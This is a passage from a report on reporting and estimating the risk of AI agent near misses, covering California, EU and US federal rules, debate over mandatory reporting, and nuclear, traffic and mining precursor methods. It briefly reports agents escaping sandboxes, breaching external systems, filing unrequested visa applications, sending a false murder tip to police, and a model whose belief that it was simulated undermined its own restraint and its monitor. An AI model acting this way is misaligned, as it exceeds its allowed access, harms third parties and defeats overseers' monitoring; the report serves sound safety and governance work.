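California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires actual harm. Those parts cover death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than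 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

One clause requires no harm. It applies if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour. Few near misses would qualify. The database agent in the earlier sections wouldn't, because it was mistaken rather than deceptive, and damage to one company's customer table would not be catastrophic.

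At a hearing in August, a state official said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this to the law's harm requirement and its exclusion of safety evaluations. If the law doesn't cover a real break-in at another company, it is unlikely to cover an attempt that a sandbox stopped.

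A report under SB 53 might not reach a public database either. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these reports are exempt from California's public-records law, although the state can share them with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state bodies.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier version of the law, asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI's proposed trigger is conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would extend the law to at least some near misses, though only those that threaten another organisation's data. But on 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) still described California's definition as narrow in *AI Goes Off Script*.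 They report that New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, and that no agent breakout so far has clearly met it.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident counts as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. An event that comes close to one of these outcomes but leads to none of them doesn't qualify. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding.

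Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, a company that has signed the code and is reporting a serious incident should include related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses, as background evidence. If no serious incident follows the near misses, the company has no incident report in which to include the data.

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, though it remains unclear whether the Act required OpenAI to report the breach.

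#### The US federal government

US federal law does not impose a general duty on AI companies to disclose dangerous incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that existing rules apply when an incident involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or meets an industry-specific trigger. A near miss usually involves none of these. One bill before Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

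The most relevant US federal text is the voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The document defines a control incident as an event in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby breaches the limits or safeguards its operator has set. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

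These definitions apply one step earlier than Wei and Heim's, because a control incident doesn't need to harm anybody. In the probability-based definition, the event $H$ becomes "the agent breaks through a control" instead of "the customer records are lost". Suppose an agent slips past a permission check and sends a delete command, but the database happens to be offline. This is a near miss under Wei and Heim's definition but an incident under the federal one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that the 20 visa applications an Anthropic model filed look a lot like a control incident, even though the State Department processed none of them.

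The federal definition also excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. This rules out all 1,054 InjecAgent cases and many records in the Agent Incident Registry. Combining federal near-miss reports with an existing database would therefore mix different kinds of events in one count.

"Reasonably foreseeable" has no numerical threshold, and the guidance advises each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores. One company might log every blocked command and another only those that got past two barriers, so their totals would differ even if their agents behaved identically. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, the reports will be more useful for learning what to fix than for comparing companies.

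A stricter process may follow. The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, it then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. But at the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly requires companies to report agents that break out.

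### Should companies have to report near misses?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that near-miss reporting should be voluntary. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wants mandatory reports for events that meet a precise threshold of harm, and a separate, trusted channel for companies to share early warnings with each other and perhaps with governments.

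By contrast, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to events in training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends mandatory independent investigation of the most serious cases, rules on what data developers must keep, and trials of safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.

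#### Too many reports

The Forum's best argument is that a broad duty to report would leave officials with too many reports to give the important ones enough time. At a rate of 1 near miss in 10,000 runs, a company that logs 10 million runs a month would have to file 1,000 reports a month. Vague definitions would also lead companies to interpret the duty differently, which would make their figures impossible to compare.

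This is a strong objection to requiring a full report on every near miss, but a weaker one to requiring any information about them. GovAI would reserve independent investigation for near misses that are serious enough, and a law could limit detailed reports similarly. For the rest, a regulator could ask for counts by severity, along with the number of runs searched and the estimated recall. California could collect these figures through a summary it already requires. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Adding a table of near misses would take little work for a company that already searches its logs, and it would supply the exposure data that every public collection lacks.

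#### Whether companies will volunteer

GovAI's best argument is that the public learned of the 2026 incidents only through outside research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Disclosure was often slow. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of the company's agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

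These events all had victims who might have found out anyway. A company can keep a near miss to itself with much less risk of discovery, so companies probably disclose near misses voluntarily less reliably than they disclose break-ins.

The Forum's members share safety information with each other, but not with the public, under an agreement they signed in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements but gives no examples or numbers, and the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found the details of how companies use the agreement unclear. The agreement also fits near misses poorly. Its examples of vulnerabilities are mostly ways for outsiders to attack a model, such as jailbreaks, so an agent that nearly deleted a database on its own initiative would have to count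 as some sort of capability.

Companies that took part in METR's assessment in February and March 2026 anonymously contributed 2 of the 44 cases in its catalogue. This is a small piece of evidence, but it doesn't suggest that confidentiality alone will bring in many reports.

#### Penalties and candour

Both sides accept that companies share less when sharing can hurt them. The Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part in a sharing scheme triggers reporting duties. Hoefer describes the same problem with mandatory reports. A useful report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is the information a plaintiff or prosecutor would want.

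GovAI's answer is safe harbours, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed similar protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Deciding how much to protect is difficult. If reporting an event gave a company immunity for the event itself, a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting. A narrower rule would stop others from using the report against the company but let them prove their case with other evidence. Near misses are the easiest place to start, because a safe harbour for them rarely deprives a victim of compensation.

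Under SB 53, penalties for failing to report give companies a small incentive not to look for incidents, because the reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers one. An Anthropic model sent its false murder tip to Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Even a 72-hour limit from discovery would not have shortened the two months before detection. A duty to keep and search logs would address this more directly than a shorter deadline, which is a good reason to adopt GovAI's recommendation on preserving data. OpenAI's proposal to California would also require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation.

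Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some of those involved an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports easier to file. They also note that developers of models with downloadable weights often can't observe incidents, because the models run on other people's machines. A reporting duty on developers would therefore yield very few reports about those models unless it also covered the companies that deploy them.

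#### Deadlines and independent investigation

The Forum also worries that short deadlines will produce unreliable reports if companies have to explain a failure before they have analysed it. Requiring a brief notice within days and the analysis weeks later would solve most of this problem. OpenAI came close to accepting this after the Medicare breach, when it apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

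Voluntary arrangements seem less able to replace independent investigation. OpenAI allowed the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face breach. But according to Mission Local, the investigators were limited to 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been. The most important question about a near miss is whether the safeguards or bad luck stopped the agent, and a company that controls the scope of an investigation can exclude that question.

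The Forum warns that reporting rules don't create the capacity to respond, and that applies here too. Rerunning a model from a branch point requires the model itself and a lot of computing power, and few governments could do it without the developer's help. Investigators would need a legal right to that help for any near miss serious enough to investigate.

#### When the count becomes a target

When a regulator, an insurer or a company's own board wants a mandatory count of near misses to fall, the easiest way to lower it is to record fewer. Neither voluntary sharing nor a safe harbour removes this danger. Suppose a company has 1,000 near misses a quarter and reports 800 of them. If its managers start receiving bonuses for lower counts and staff report only 400 the next quarter, the published figure will halve even though the agents' behaviour hasn't changed.

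A regulator can make this harder by judging companies on how well they search. If the company has to plant known cases in its logs and report how many its staff found and recorded, the fall from 80% to 40% will show up as lower recall. People should then question the search before treating an unexpectedly low count as good news.

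## Turning precursors into a risk estimate

Estimating risk from near misses requires weighting each one by its chance of ending in harm. A simple count treats a delete command that three more barriers could have stopped the same as one that only a backup undid. Nuclear engineers have weighted events this way since 1979, but they know far more about how often their safety systems fail than anyone knows about the barriers around agents.

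### How the nuclear programme scores an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A precursor is an observed event that completes part of a known path to a serious failure, in this case damage to the reactor core. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains that the programme started with an advantage because the law already required plants to report every failure of a safety function. NRC inspectors work at each plant, so operators can't easily hide an event.

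NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure, which in simplified form is:

1. Reviewers compare 100 to 200 plant reports a year with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power, and discard about 85% of them.
2. An analyst places each remaining event on an event tree. The tree starts from a disturbance and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works or fails. Every path ends in either a safe state or core damage.
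3. The analyst marks the systems that failed in the real event as failed and leaves the others at their usual failure rates.
4. The software adds up the probabilities of all the paths that still lead to core damage.
5. An event that scores at least 1 in a million is a precursor. One that scores at least 1 in 1,000 is a significant precursor, and the NRC reports it to Congress.

Giving a system its usual failure rate, even though it worked in the real event, is the same choice as treating the permission check "as installed" in the earlier database agent table.

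In June 1985, for example, the Davis-Besse plant lost its main feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. Operators then cut off the emergency supply by mistake, and a relief valve didn't close properly. The operators restored the emergency supply at the equipment and closed a second valve, and the core was not damaged. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 1 in 100.

The programme also scores faults during which no disturbance occurred, by calculating how much they raised the chance of core damage while they lasted. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, give the example of a backup cooling pump that is out of order for a month. With the pump broken, the model gives 7.4 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year), compared with 3.9 normally. Over one month,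 this difference raises the chance of core damage by about 3 in a million, so the broken pump is a precursor.

Developers could use this to score conditions such as a sandbox with an open internet connection, which don't fit the definition of a near miss. Suppose a permission check is off for a week, and agents send a mistaken delete command about once every 50 weeks. Using the earlier figures, each command has a 0.005 chance of destroying the table with the check on and a 0.5 chance with it off. The week without the check raised the expected number of losses from 0.0001 to 0.01, even if no agent sent a mistaken delete command. If an agent did send one that week, developers following the NRC's approach would use the higher of the score for the week and the score for the command, instead of adding them.

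The NRC also looks for faults that overlapped. If an emergency generator fails its monthly test, it may have been broken since the previous test, so analysts check whether the other generator was down for maintenance during that month. To do the same for agents, a developer would have to log when each barrier was working, as well as what the agents did.

A dramatic event doesn't always get a high score. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant caused an automatic shutdown. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the event a score of 6 in a million. The cut-off for events that start with a disturbance is higher at some plants than at others, and Waterford's is 18 in a million, so the fire didn't count as a precursor. But a failed gasket that put an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant out of action for 195 days did count. The year's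 165 reports yielded nine precursors, and an inspection added a tenth.

### Adding up the scores

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, show how to get from scores to a rate. Suppose precursor $i$ has probability $q_i$ of occurring in some period, and harm follows it with probability $p_i$. If harm never occurs without a precursor, the expected number of harm events is the sum of all the $q_i p_i$. Nobody knows the $q_i$, but the record shows which precursors occurred, so the estimator simply adds up $p_i$ for those and divides by the exposure $E$:

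$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i\ \text{observed}} p_i$$

The risk estimate can fall even when precursors are no less common. According to Sattison, analysts found 169 precursors at US reactors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. They found another 58 in 1980 and 1981 alone, but the estimate fell to 0.16 per 1,000 because these events were less dangerous.

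Here is an invented example for agents. A developer searches 10 million runs, none of which ended in harm, and finds 40 precursors.

| Probability of harm | Precursors | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Total | 40 | 0.32 |

The estimate is 0.32 harm events per 10 million runs, or 3.2 per 100 million. The rule of three, applied to the clean record alone, would give only an upper limit of 30 per 100 million. The precursors are therefore much more informative, if their probabilities are right.

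One event accounts for over 60% of the total. If its probability were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the total would fall from 0.32 to 0.14. Risk was similarly concentrated in US reactors, where two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total.

Suppose that in the 0.2 event an agent wiped a database that no permission check protected, and the company recovered the data from a backup. One of the company's five practice restores had failed, so it estimated the chance that the backup would have been unusable at 0.2. The 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 0.005 to 0.72, so the sum could be from about 0.13 to 0.84. Fifty more practice restores would probably improve the estimate more than searching another 10 million logs.

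The estimate also depends on which precursors happen to occur in the sample. If events like this one occur on average once in 10 million runs, 37% of samples that size will contain none, and the sum in those samples will typically be about 0.12. Even if every probability is exact, the standard error of the sum is about $\sqrt{\sum p_i^2}$, or 0.20. One observed event is compatible with a long-run average as high as 4.7 per 10 million runs, which would raise the estimate to about 11 per 100 million.

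The developer also has to correct for recall. If the search finds half of the precursors at every level of danger, the sum doubles to 0.64, or 6.4 harm events per 100 million runs. If it finds 50% of the milder precursors but 90% of those at 0.2, the corrected sum is 0.46. If it still finds 50% of the milder ones but only 20% of those at 0.2, perhaps because the most dangerous ones look like routine work, the corrected sum is 1.24. Overall recall is about 50% in all three cases, so a developer who plants known cases to measure recall should include plenty of highly dangerous ones.

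The sum leaves out events below the cut-off, which hardly matters for reactors. Of the 63 precursors that analysts found for 1985, when the programme still listed very low scores, 23 scored below 1 in a million and together contributed less than 0.1% of the total. It may matter more for agents because they do so much more. If the 10 million runs also contained 2,000 events with a 0.0001 chance of harm, those would add 0.2 to the sum, as much as the worst event did. It is sensible to score a random sample of the milder events before ignoring them.

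### Counting the same risk twice

Adding up the scores can count some of the risk more than once. Suppose agents send 100 mistaken delete commands. The permission check refuses 99 and misses one, and a backup restores the table it deleted. As before, each command had a 0.005 chance of causing a loss when the agent sent it, so the expected number of losses from all 100 is 0.5.

Under the NRC's scoring rules, each refused command gets 0.005, but the command that got through gets 0.5 because only the backup was left. The sum is

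$$99 \times 0.005 + 0.5 = 0.995,$$

about twice the correct figure. The 99 scores already include the chance that a command slips past the check, and the sum counts that chance again when it happens. With more barriers, the same risk can enter the sum more times, so adding a barrier can make the estimate less accurate even though it makes the agent safer.

Events that end in harm have the same problem. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the NRC gave Three Mile Island a probability of 1, although the valve that stuck open there might have closed. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996) show in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* that the sum overestimates the accident rate. They propose a Bayesian alternative that uses the successes of safety systems as well as their failures.

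Statisticians have proposed several other estimators. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the sum with methods by Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson on reactor data from 1990 to 1993. Nobody knows the true accident rate for those years, so the comparison can show how far the methods disagree but not which is most accurate. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, compared several estimators by simulation, where the researcher sets the true rate and can check the estimates against it.

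Developers can avoid most of the double counting by scoring each run, including runs that ended in harm, at the point where its probability of harm first reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.002, that point is when the agent sends the command, so all 100 commands score 0.005 and the sum is 0.5. Developers can still use a run's highest probability to decide whether it is a near miss, but adding up the highest probabilities would bring back the double counting.

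Another objection is that the early nuclear studies used the same data twice. In its report on the precursors of 1980 and 1981, the NRC calculated the failure rates of safety systems from the precursors themselves. For example, eight failures of one emergency cooling system counted as events in the sum and also raised the failure rate that the analysts assumed for that system in other events. An unlucky run of failures therefore distorted the estimate in two ways.

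For agents, reusing the data would also lose most of the benefit of counting near misses. Suppose the developer knows the check's 1% failure rate only from the 100 commands. The estimate is then 100 × (1/100) × 0.5, which is just the number of misses times 0.5, so the 99 refusals don't affect it. They become informative if the developer tests the check separately, for example with 10,000 planted commands, because the failure rate then comes from far more than one miss. Ayoub and colleagues similarly take most of their failure rates from national reliability data.

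Using the sum is reasonable because it overstates the danger of reactors, and regulators usually prefer errors in that direction. The double counting also doesn't affect the ranking of individual events, which was one of the NRC's original purposes. But double counting matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new barrier was worth adding.

### Extrapolating from how close events came

An event tree needs a failure rate for every barrier. In 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko described a method from traffic conflict research that doesn't need these rates. It requires a measure of how close an event came to harm, which reaches zero when harm occurs. At a road junction, this could be the time between one car leaving a spot and a crossing car arriving there. The researchers record many of these gaps, keep the shortest ones, fit a curve to them and use it to estimate the chance of a gap of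 zero, which would be a collision.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. For a wide range of distributions, values beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If the threshold is a gap of 1 second and $y$ is the amount by which a gap falls short of it, then

$$P(\text{shortfall} > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

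where $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the shortfall and $\xi$ controls how quickly extreme values become rarer. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. A collision corresponds to $y = 1$. *Use of crash surrogates and exceedance statistics to estimate road safety* uses a Pareto-based method like this to estimate the chance of a collision given a precursor.

Suppose cameras record 500 gaps under 1 second and no collisions, and $\sigma$ is 0.2 seconds.

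| $\xi$ | Chance that a gap under 1 second is a collision | Expected collisions in 500 such gaps |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 8.7 |

An estimate of $\xi$ from 500 observations has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.09. A researcher whose best estimate of $\xi$ was zero could therefore hardly rule out either 0.5 or 8.7 collisions. The method replaces assumptions about barriers with an assumption about the shape of the tail, and the result is very sensitive to that assumption.

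Agents have no obvious equivalent of the gap between two cars. Some candidates are:

| Measure of closeness | Harm occurs at | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of barriers left | 0 | Only a few possible values, and barriers differ in strength |
| Number of tool calls needed to cause harm | 0 | An agent with a live password may be one call away all day |
| Money left before a loss limit | $0 | Suits only harms that build up gradually |
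| $-\log p$, from resampling | 0 | Needs many reruns for each event |

The loss limit is the closest parallel to traffic. If an agent issues refunds and a refund above $10,000 counts as harm, the developer can fit a tail distribution to the large refunds below that amount and extrapolate to estimate how often refunds will exceed it. This works only if the same process produces both. An agent that tends to refund slightly too much might issue refunds of $6,000, $8,000 and eventually $11,000, but one that misplaces a decimal point could go straight from $300 to $30,000, with no sign of the risk in its earlier refunds.

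The probability of harm, $p$, applies to almost any kind of event, and its negative logarithm reaches zero when harm is certain. But once the developer has estimated $p$ for every precursor, the sum of those values gives the expected number of harmful events, without assuming anything about the tail of the distribution. Extrapolation would be more useful before release, when a developer has measured $p$ in a thousand test situations and wants to know how high $p$ might be in the worst of a million.

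### Applying these methods to agents

The nuclear method transfers best to simple barriers such as permission checks and backups, because developers can test them thousands of times. It is much less reliable when several barriers depend on the judgement of language models.

#### Barriers that fail together

Suppose a permission check and a monitor each miss 1% of dangerous commands. If they fail independently, both miss 1 dangerous command in 10,000. Nuclear analysts allow for shared causes with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that would also affect its duplicates. Ayoub and colleagues use 2% to 20% for duplicate parts of the same safety system. With a beta factor of 10%, the check and the monitor would both miss about 11 dangerous commands in 10,000, so assuming independence would understate the risk by a factor of about 11.

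The beta factor could be much higher for two language models that read the same transcript. In the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the model mistakenly believed that its environment was simulated, and this belief undermined both its own restraint and the monitor that read its reasoning. With a beta factor of 50%, the two barriers in the earlier example would both miss about 50 commands in 10,000.

*An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) describes precursors as a rich source of information on how failures depend on each other, and notes that a safety system generally fails at a different rate in an accident than in normal conditions. A permission check that catches 99% of randomly generated commands might catch a much smaller share of the commands an agent writes after several refusals. Developers should therefore test barriers on commands from real precursors and, whenever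 one barrier fails, check whether the others would have failed too.

#### Many copies of one model

A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and they can all make the same mistake. This can make harm events cluster without changing their expected number. With 0.32 expected harm events in 10 million runs, the chance of at least one is 27% if they occur independently but 1.6% if they come in batches of 20. With batches, customers would probably see a long quiet period and then 20 losses at once, so a clean record would be even less reassuring than if the events were independent.

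The NRC has the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2024 it listed one failed generator part at the Susquehanna plant as two precursors, one for each reactor it affected. Both precursors belong in the sum, because both reactors were at greater risk, but they aren't independent evidence of how often such parts fail. A developer should likewise include every affected run in the sum, but group the runs by cause when calculating the margin of error.

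#### Models that change every few months

The NRC can look for trends over a decade because reactors change slowly. A developer may replace a model before it has completed enough runs to produce a highly dangerous precursor. Suppose a new model is as risky as the old one in the example. There is a 90% chance that it produces no precursor at 0.2 in its first million runs, and the estimate will then typically be about 1.2 harm events per 100 million runs instead of 3.2. Most new models would therefore look safer than the ones they replaced, even if they were just as risky.

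One solution is to start from the earlier models' rates and adjust them as data on the new model comes in. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) describes an estimator that could be adapted for this and demonstrates it on the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig accident. The developer can also reuse its measurements of backups, which don't depend on the model. But it should retest permission checks and monitors, since a more capable model may write commands they weren't designed to catch.

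#### Paths that nobody thought of

An event tree contains only the paths its designers know about. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models did not cover 30% of US precursors between 2000 and 2010, even though engineers had worked on nuclear power for decades and understood its physics well. In 1990, analysts scored 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or the reports lacked information.

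The gaps are probably larger for agents. A tree for an agent that practises tasks on random web pages would be very unlikely to include a false tip to the police about a murder. Resampling helps in such cases because researchers can rerun the model from the branch point without a tree. But they still need to know what would have happened next, such as how often the police's spam filter misses a false tip, and the agent's developer can't measure that.

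Some paths produce no precursors before the first disaster. If an agent can destroy a database with one command, and no check or backup exists, each run ends in either ordinary work or a total loss. That path adds nothing to the sum until the loss happens, however likely the loss is. Engineers have to find such paths by examining what the agent has access to.

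## What other industries' records show about prediction

Scoring precursors and extrapolating from close events both assume that near misses are connected to serious failures. Researchers have tested that assumption using records of both kinds of event from mines, building sites, airports and roads.

### The safety triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, published a ratio based on industrial accident reports. For every accident with a major injury, he counted 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. The numbers form a triangle when drawn as layers. According to *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018), the ratio was based on about 50,000 incidents. The original data no longer exist, so nobody can check it.

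People use the triangle to support two claims that they often confuse. One is that the ratio is stable, with about 300 near misses for every major injury. The other is that reducing small accidents reduces serious ones. The second claim could be false even if the ratio held across a whole industry. If a warehouse buys better gloves, its workers will cut their fingers less often, which will change the warehouse's ratio, but its forklifts will be just as likely to run someone over.

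The ratio is clearly not constant. An analysis of 1.7 million accident reports in the 1960s found 600 near misses per serious injury, twice Heinrich's figure. A study of work in confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Some of the variation comes from different definitions of "minor" and "serious", but some comes from the hazards themselves, since fumes in a tank are more likely to kill than a slippery floor.

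Near misses can be used to estimate the risk of deaths if workplaces with more near misses also tend to have more deaths, perhaps because careless management causes both. The ratio between the two doesn't have to be the same everywhere, and preventing near misses doesn't have to prevent deaths.

### Thirteen years of mining records

The largest test comes from US mines, which must report certain dangerous events to the federal government even when nobody gets hurt. These include unplanned roof falls, fires lasting more than 30 minutes, and failures of hoisting equipment. Yorio and Moore followed more than 27,000 mines from 2000 to 2012 and checked whether a mine's events in one year predicted a death there in the next. Only 574 of the mines, about 2%, had a fatal accident during that period.

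| One more event of this kind in a year | Change in the odds of a fatal accident next year | Change after adjusting for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | +8% | +2% |
| Injury needing treatment, no lost days | +19% | About +1%, not significant |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | +10% | About +1%, not significant |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 times as high | +37% |

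Near misses at mines predicted deaths, but much of the raw association came from differences in mine size. A mine whose staff work ten times as many hours will have more roof falls and more deaths, even if each hour is no more dangerous.

The association that remains after adjustment is weak. Suppose a mine has a 1% chance of a fatal accident next year. Ten extra near misses would raise that to about 2.1% using the unadjusted figure, but only to 1.2% using the adjusted one. An inspector choosing which of 27,000 mines to visit might still find this useful, but the manager of a single mine would have little reason for alarm.

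The results also show why a total that counts every event equally is a poor guide. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Heinrich Revisited* that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one permanently disabling injury, apparently by dividing one percentage by the other. But odds ratios multiply, so the unadjusted figures imply about 25 ($1.08^{25} \approx 6.8$). Even at 25 to 1, a mine could halve its near misses and still become more dangerous if it had one more disabling injury.

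The triangle appeared only with some ways of sorting the injuries. In the table, injuries without lost days predict deaths better than the supposedly more serious injuries with lost days. When Yorio and Moore instead grouped mines by total days lost, the risk of a fatal accident rose steadily with the number of days. After they adjusted for hours, the odds of a fatal accident were 2.7 times as high at mines with more than 100 lost days as at mines with none.

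### Different accidents, different causes

The safety specialist Fred Manuele has argued that fatal accidents often happen without warning from smaller ones. According to Yorio and Moore, the evidence on this is mixed, because some researchers have found that minor and serious accidents have different causes and others have found that they have similar ones.

The mining data give Manuele's argument considerable support. Moore and colleagues list the main causes of each kind of event:

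| Cause | Share of near misses | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Roof falls | 73% | 9% |
| Hoisting | 14% | Not among the ten main causes |
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 0.4% | 29% |
| Machinery | Not among the ten main causes | 19% |

The reporting rule explains some of this mismatch. A mine has to report an unplanned roof fall that injures nobody, but it doesn't have to report a truck that narrowly misses a miner. The near-miss record therefore contains almost nothing about the most common cause of death.

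The main reason near misses predicted deaths can't be that the same events sometimes turned out worse. Moore and colleagues suggest that safety culture may be the link, since managers who prevent one kind of accident tend to prevent others. The type of mine could also explain it. Roof falls happen underground, and 46% of the mines in the study were sand and gravel operations, which are mostly open pits. Underground mines may well be more dangerous in other ways, and the adjusted model doesn't include the type of mine, so a high near-miss count may partly indicate that a mine is underground.

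The same could happen with AI agents. Near-miss counts would probably distinguish agents that have live database passwords from agents that only search documents, but the developer already knows which agents have passwords. A more useful test would compare agents that do the same work with the same access.

Some construction researchers now focus on near misses that could have killed someone. One cut-off is 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of an 80 kg person falling 2 metres. Near misses above it seem to share contributing factors with fatal accidents. Using this cut-off is similar to requiring a specific harm event $H$, as in the probability-based definition, because it excludes minor injuries such as cut fingers from a count meant to predict deaths.

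### Records where fewer reports meant more deaths

*Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) cites a study by Saloniemi and Oksanen that found the reverse of the mining result. In Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, fatality rates were higher where incident rates were lower, with a correlation of −0.82. Dekker and Pitzer take this to mean that building sites with fewer reported incidents had more deaths. But annual figures can also produce a correlation that strong if one rate rises over 15 years and the other falls for unrelated reasons. The figure of −0.82 alone therefore doesn't show that sites with fewer reported incidents are more dangerous.

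*Measuring Workplace Risks across States* (Mendeloff and Gray, 2020) compared construction deaths with reported injuries serious enough to disrupt work, in 24 US states from 1996 to 2014. States with higher reported injury rates tended to have lower fatality rates (correlation −0.37). Employers in Georgia reported injuries at half the rate of those in Wisconsin, but Georgia's fatality rate was 2.5 times as high.

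Mendeloff and Gray think that employers in some states discourage workers from reporting injuries and also do less to prevent accidents. Deaths are hard to hide, so the danger in those states shows up in the fatality rate but not in the reported injury rate. They point out that reported injury rates are 30–40% lower in states where injured workers must wait seven days for compensation than in states where they wait three.

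Different causes of deaths and injuries may not explain the negative correlation. Mendeloff and Gray had already excluded most road crashes and violence, which kill many construction workers but cause few of the other injuries. They also argue that unrelated causes would produce a correlation near zero, not a negative one. With only 24 states, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to +0.04, so the true correlation could be zero, but even then injury rates would not help identify the most dangerous states.

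Dekker and Pitzer also cite research that found airline passengers were more likely to die on carriers that reported fewer incidents. They conclude that the supposed link between incidents and accidents has no empirical support, or at best a very troubled basis. That conclusion goes too far, given the later mining study. US mines must by law report specific events, and inspectors enforce this, which probably makes reporting more uniform than among building firms in different states.

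### Why reports can rise as safety improves

Changes in reporting can also reverse the apparent trend in near misses within one organisation. Suppose a building firm has 200 near misses a year and its staff report 10% of them, which makes 20 reports. A new manager repairs the scaffolding and promises not to punish anyone who reports a mistake. The next year the firm has 120 near misses and staff report 60% of them, so the number of reports more than triples to 72 even though the firm is safer.

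The aviation industry has worked hard to encourage such reports. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for groups such as pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and technicians.

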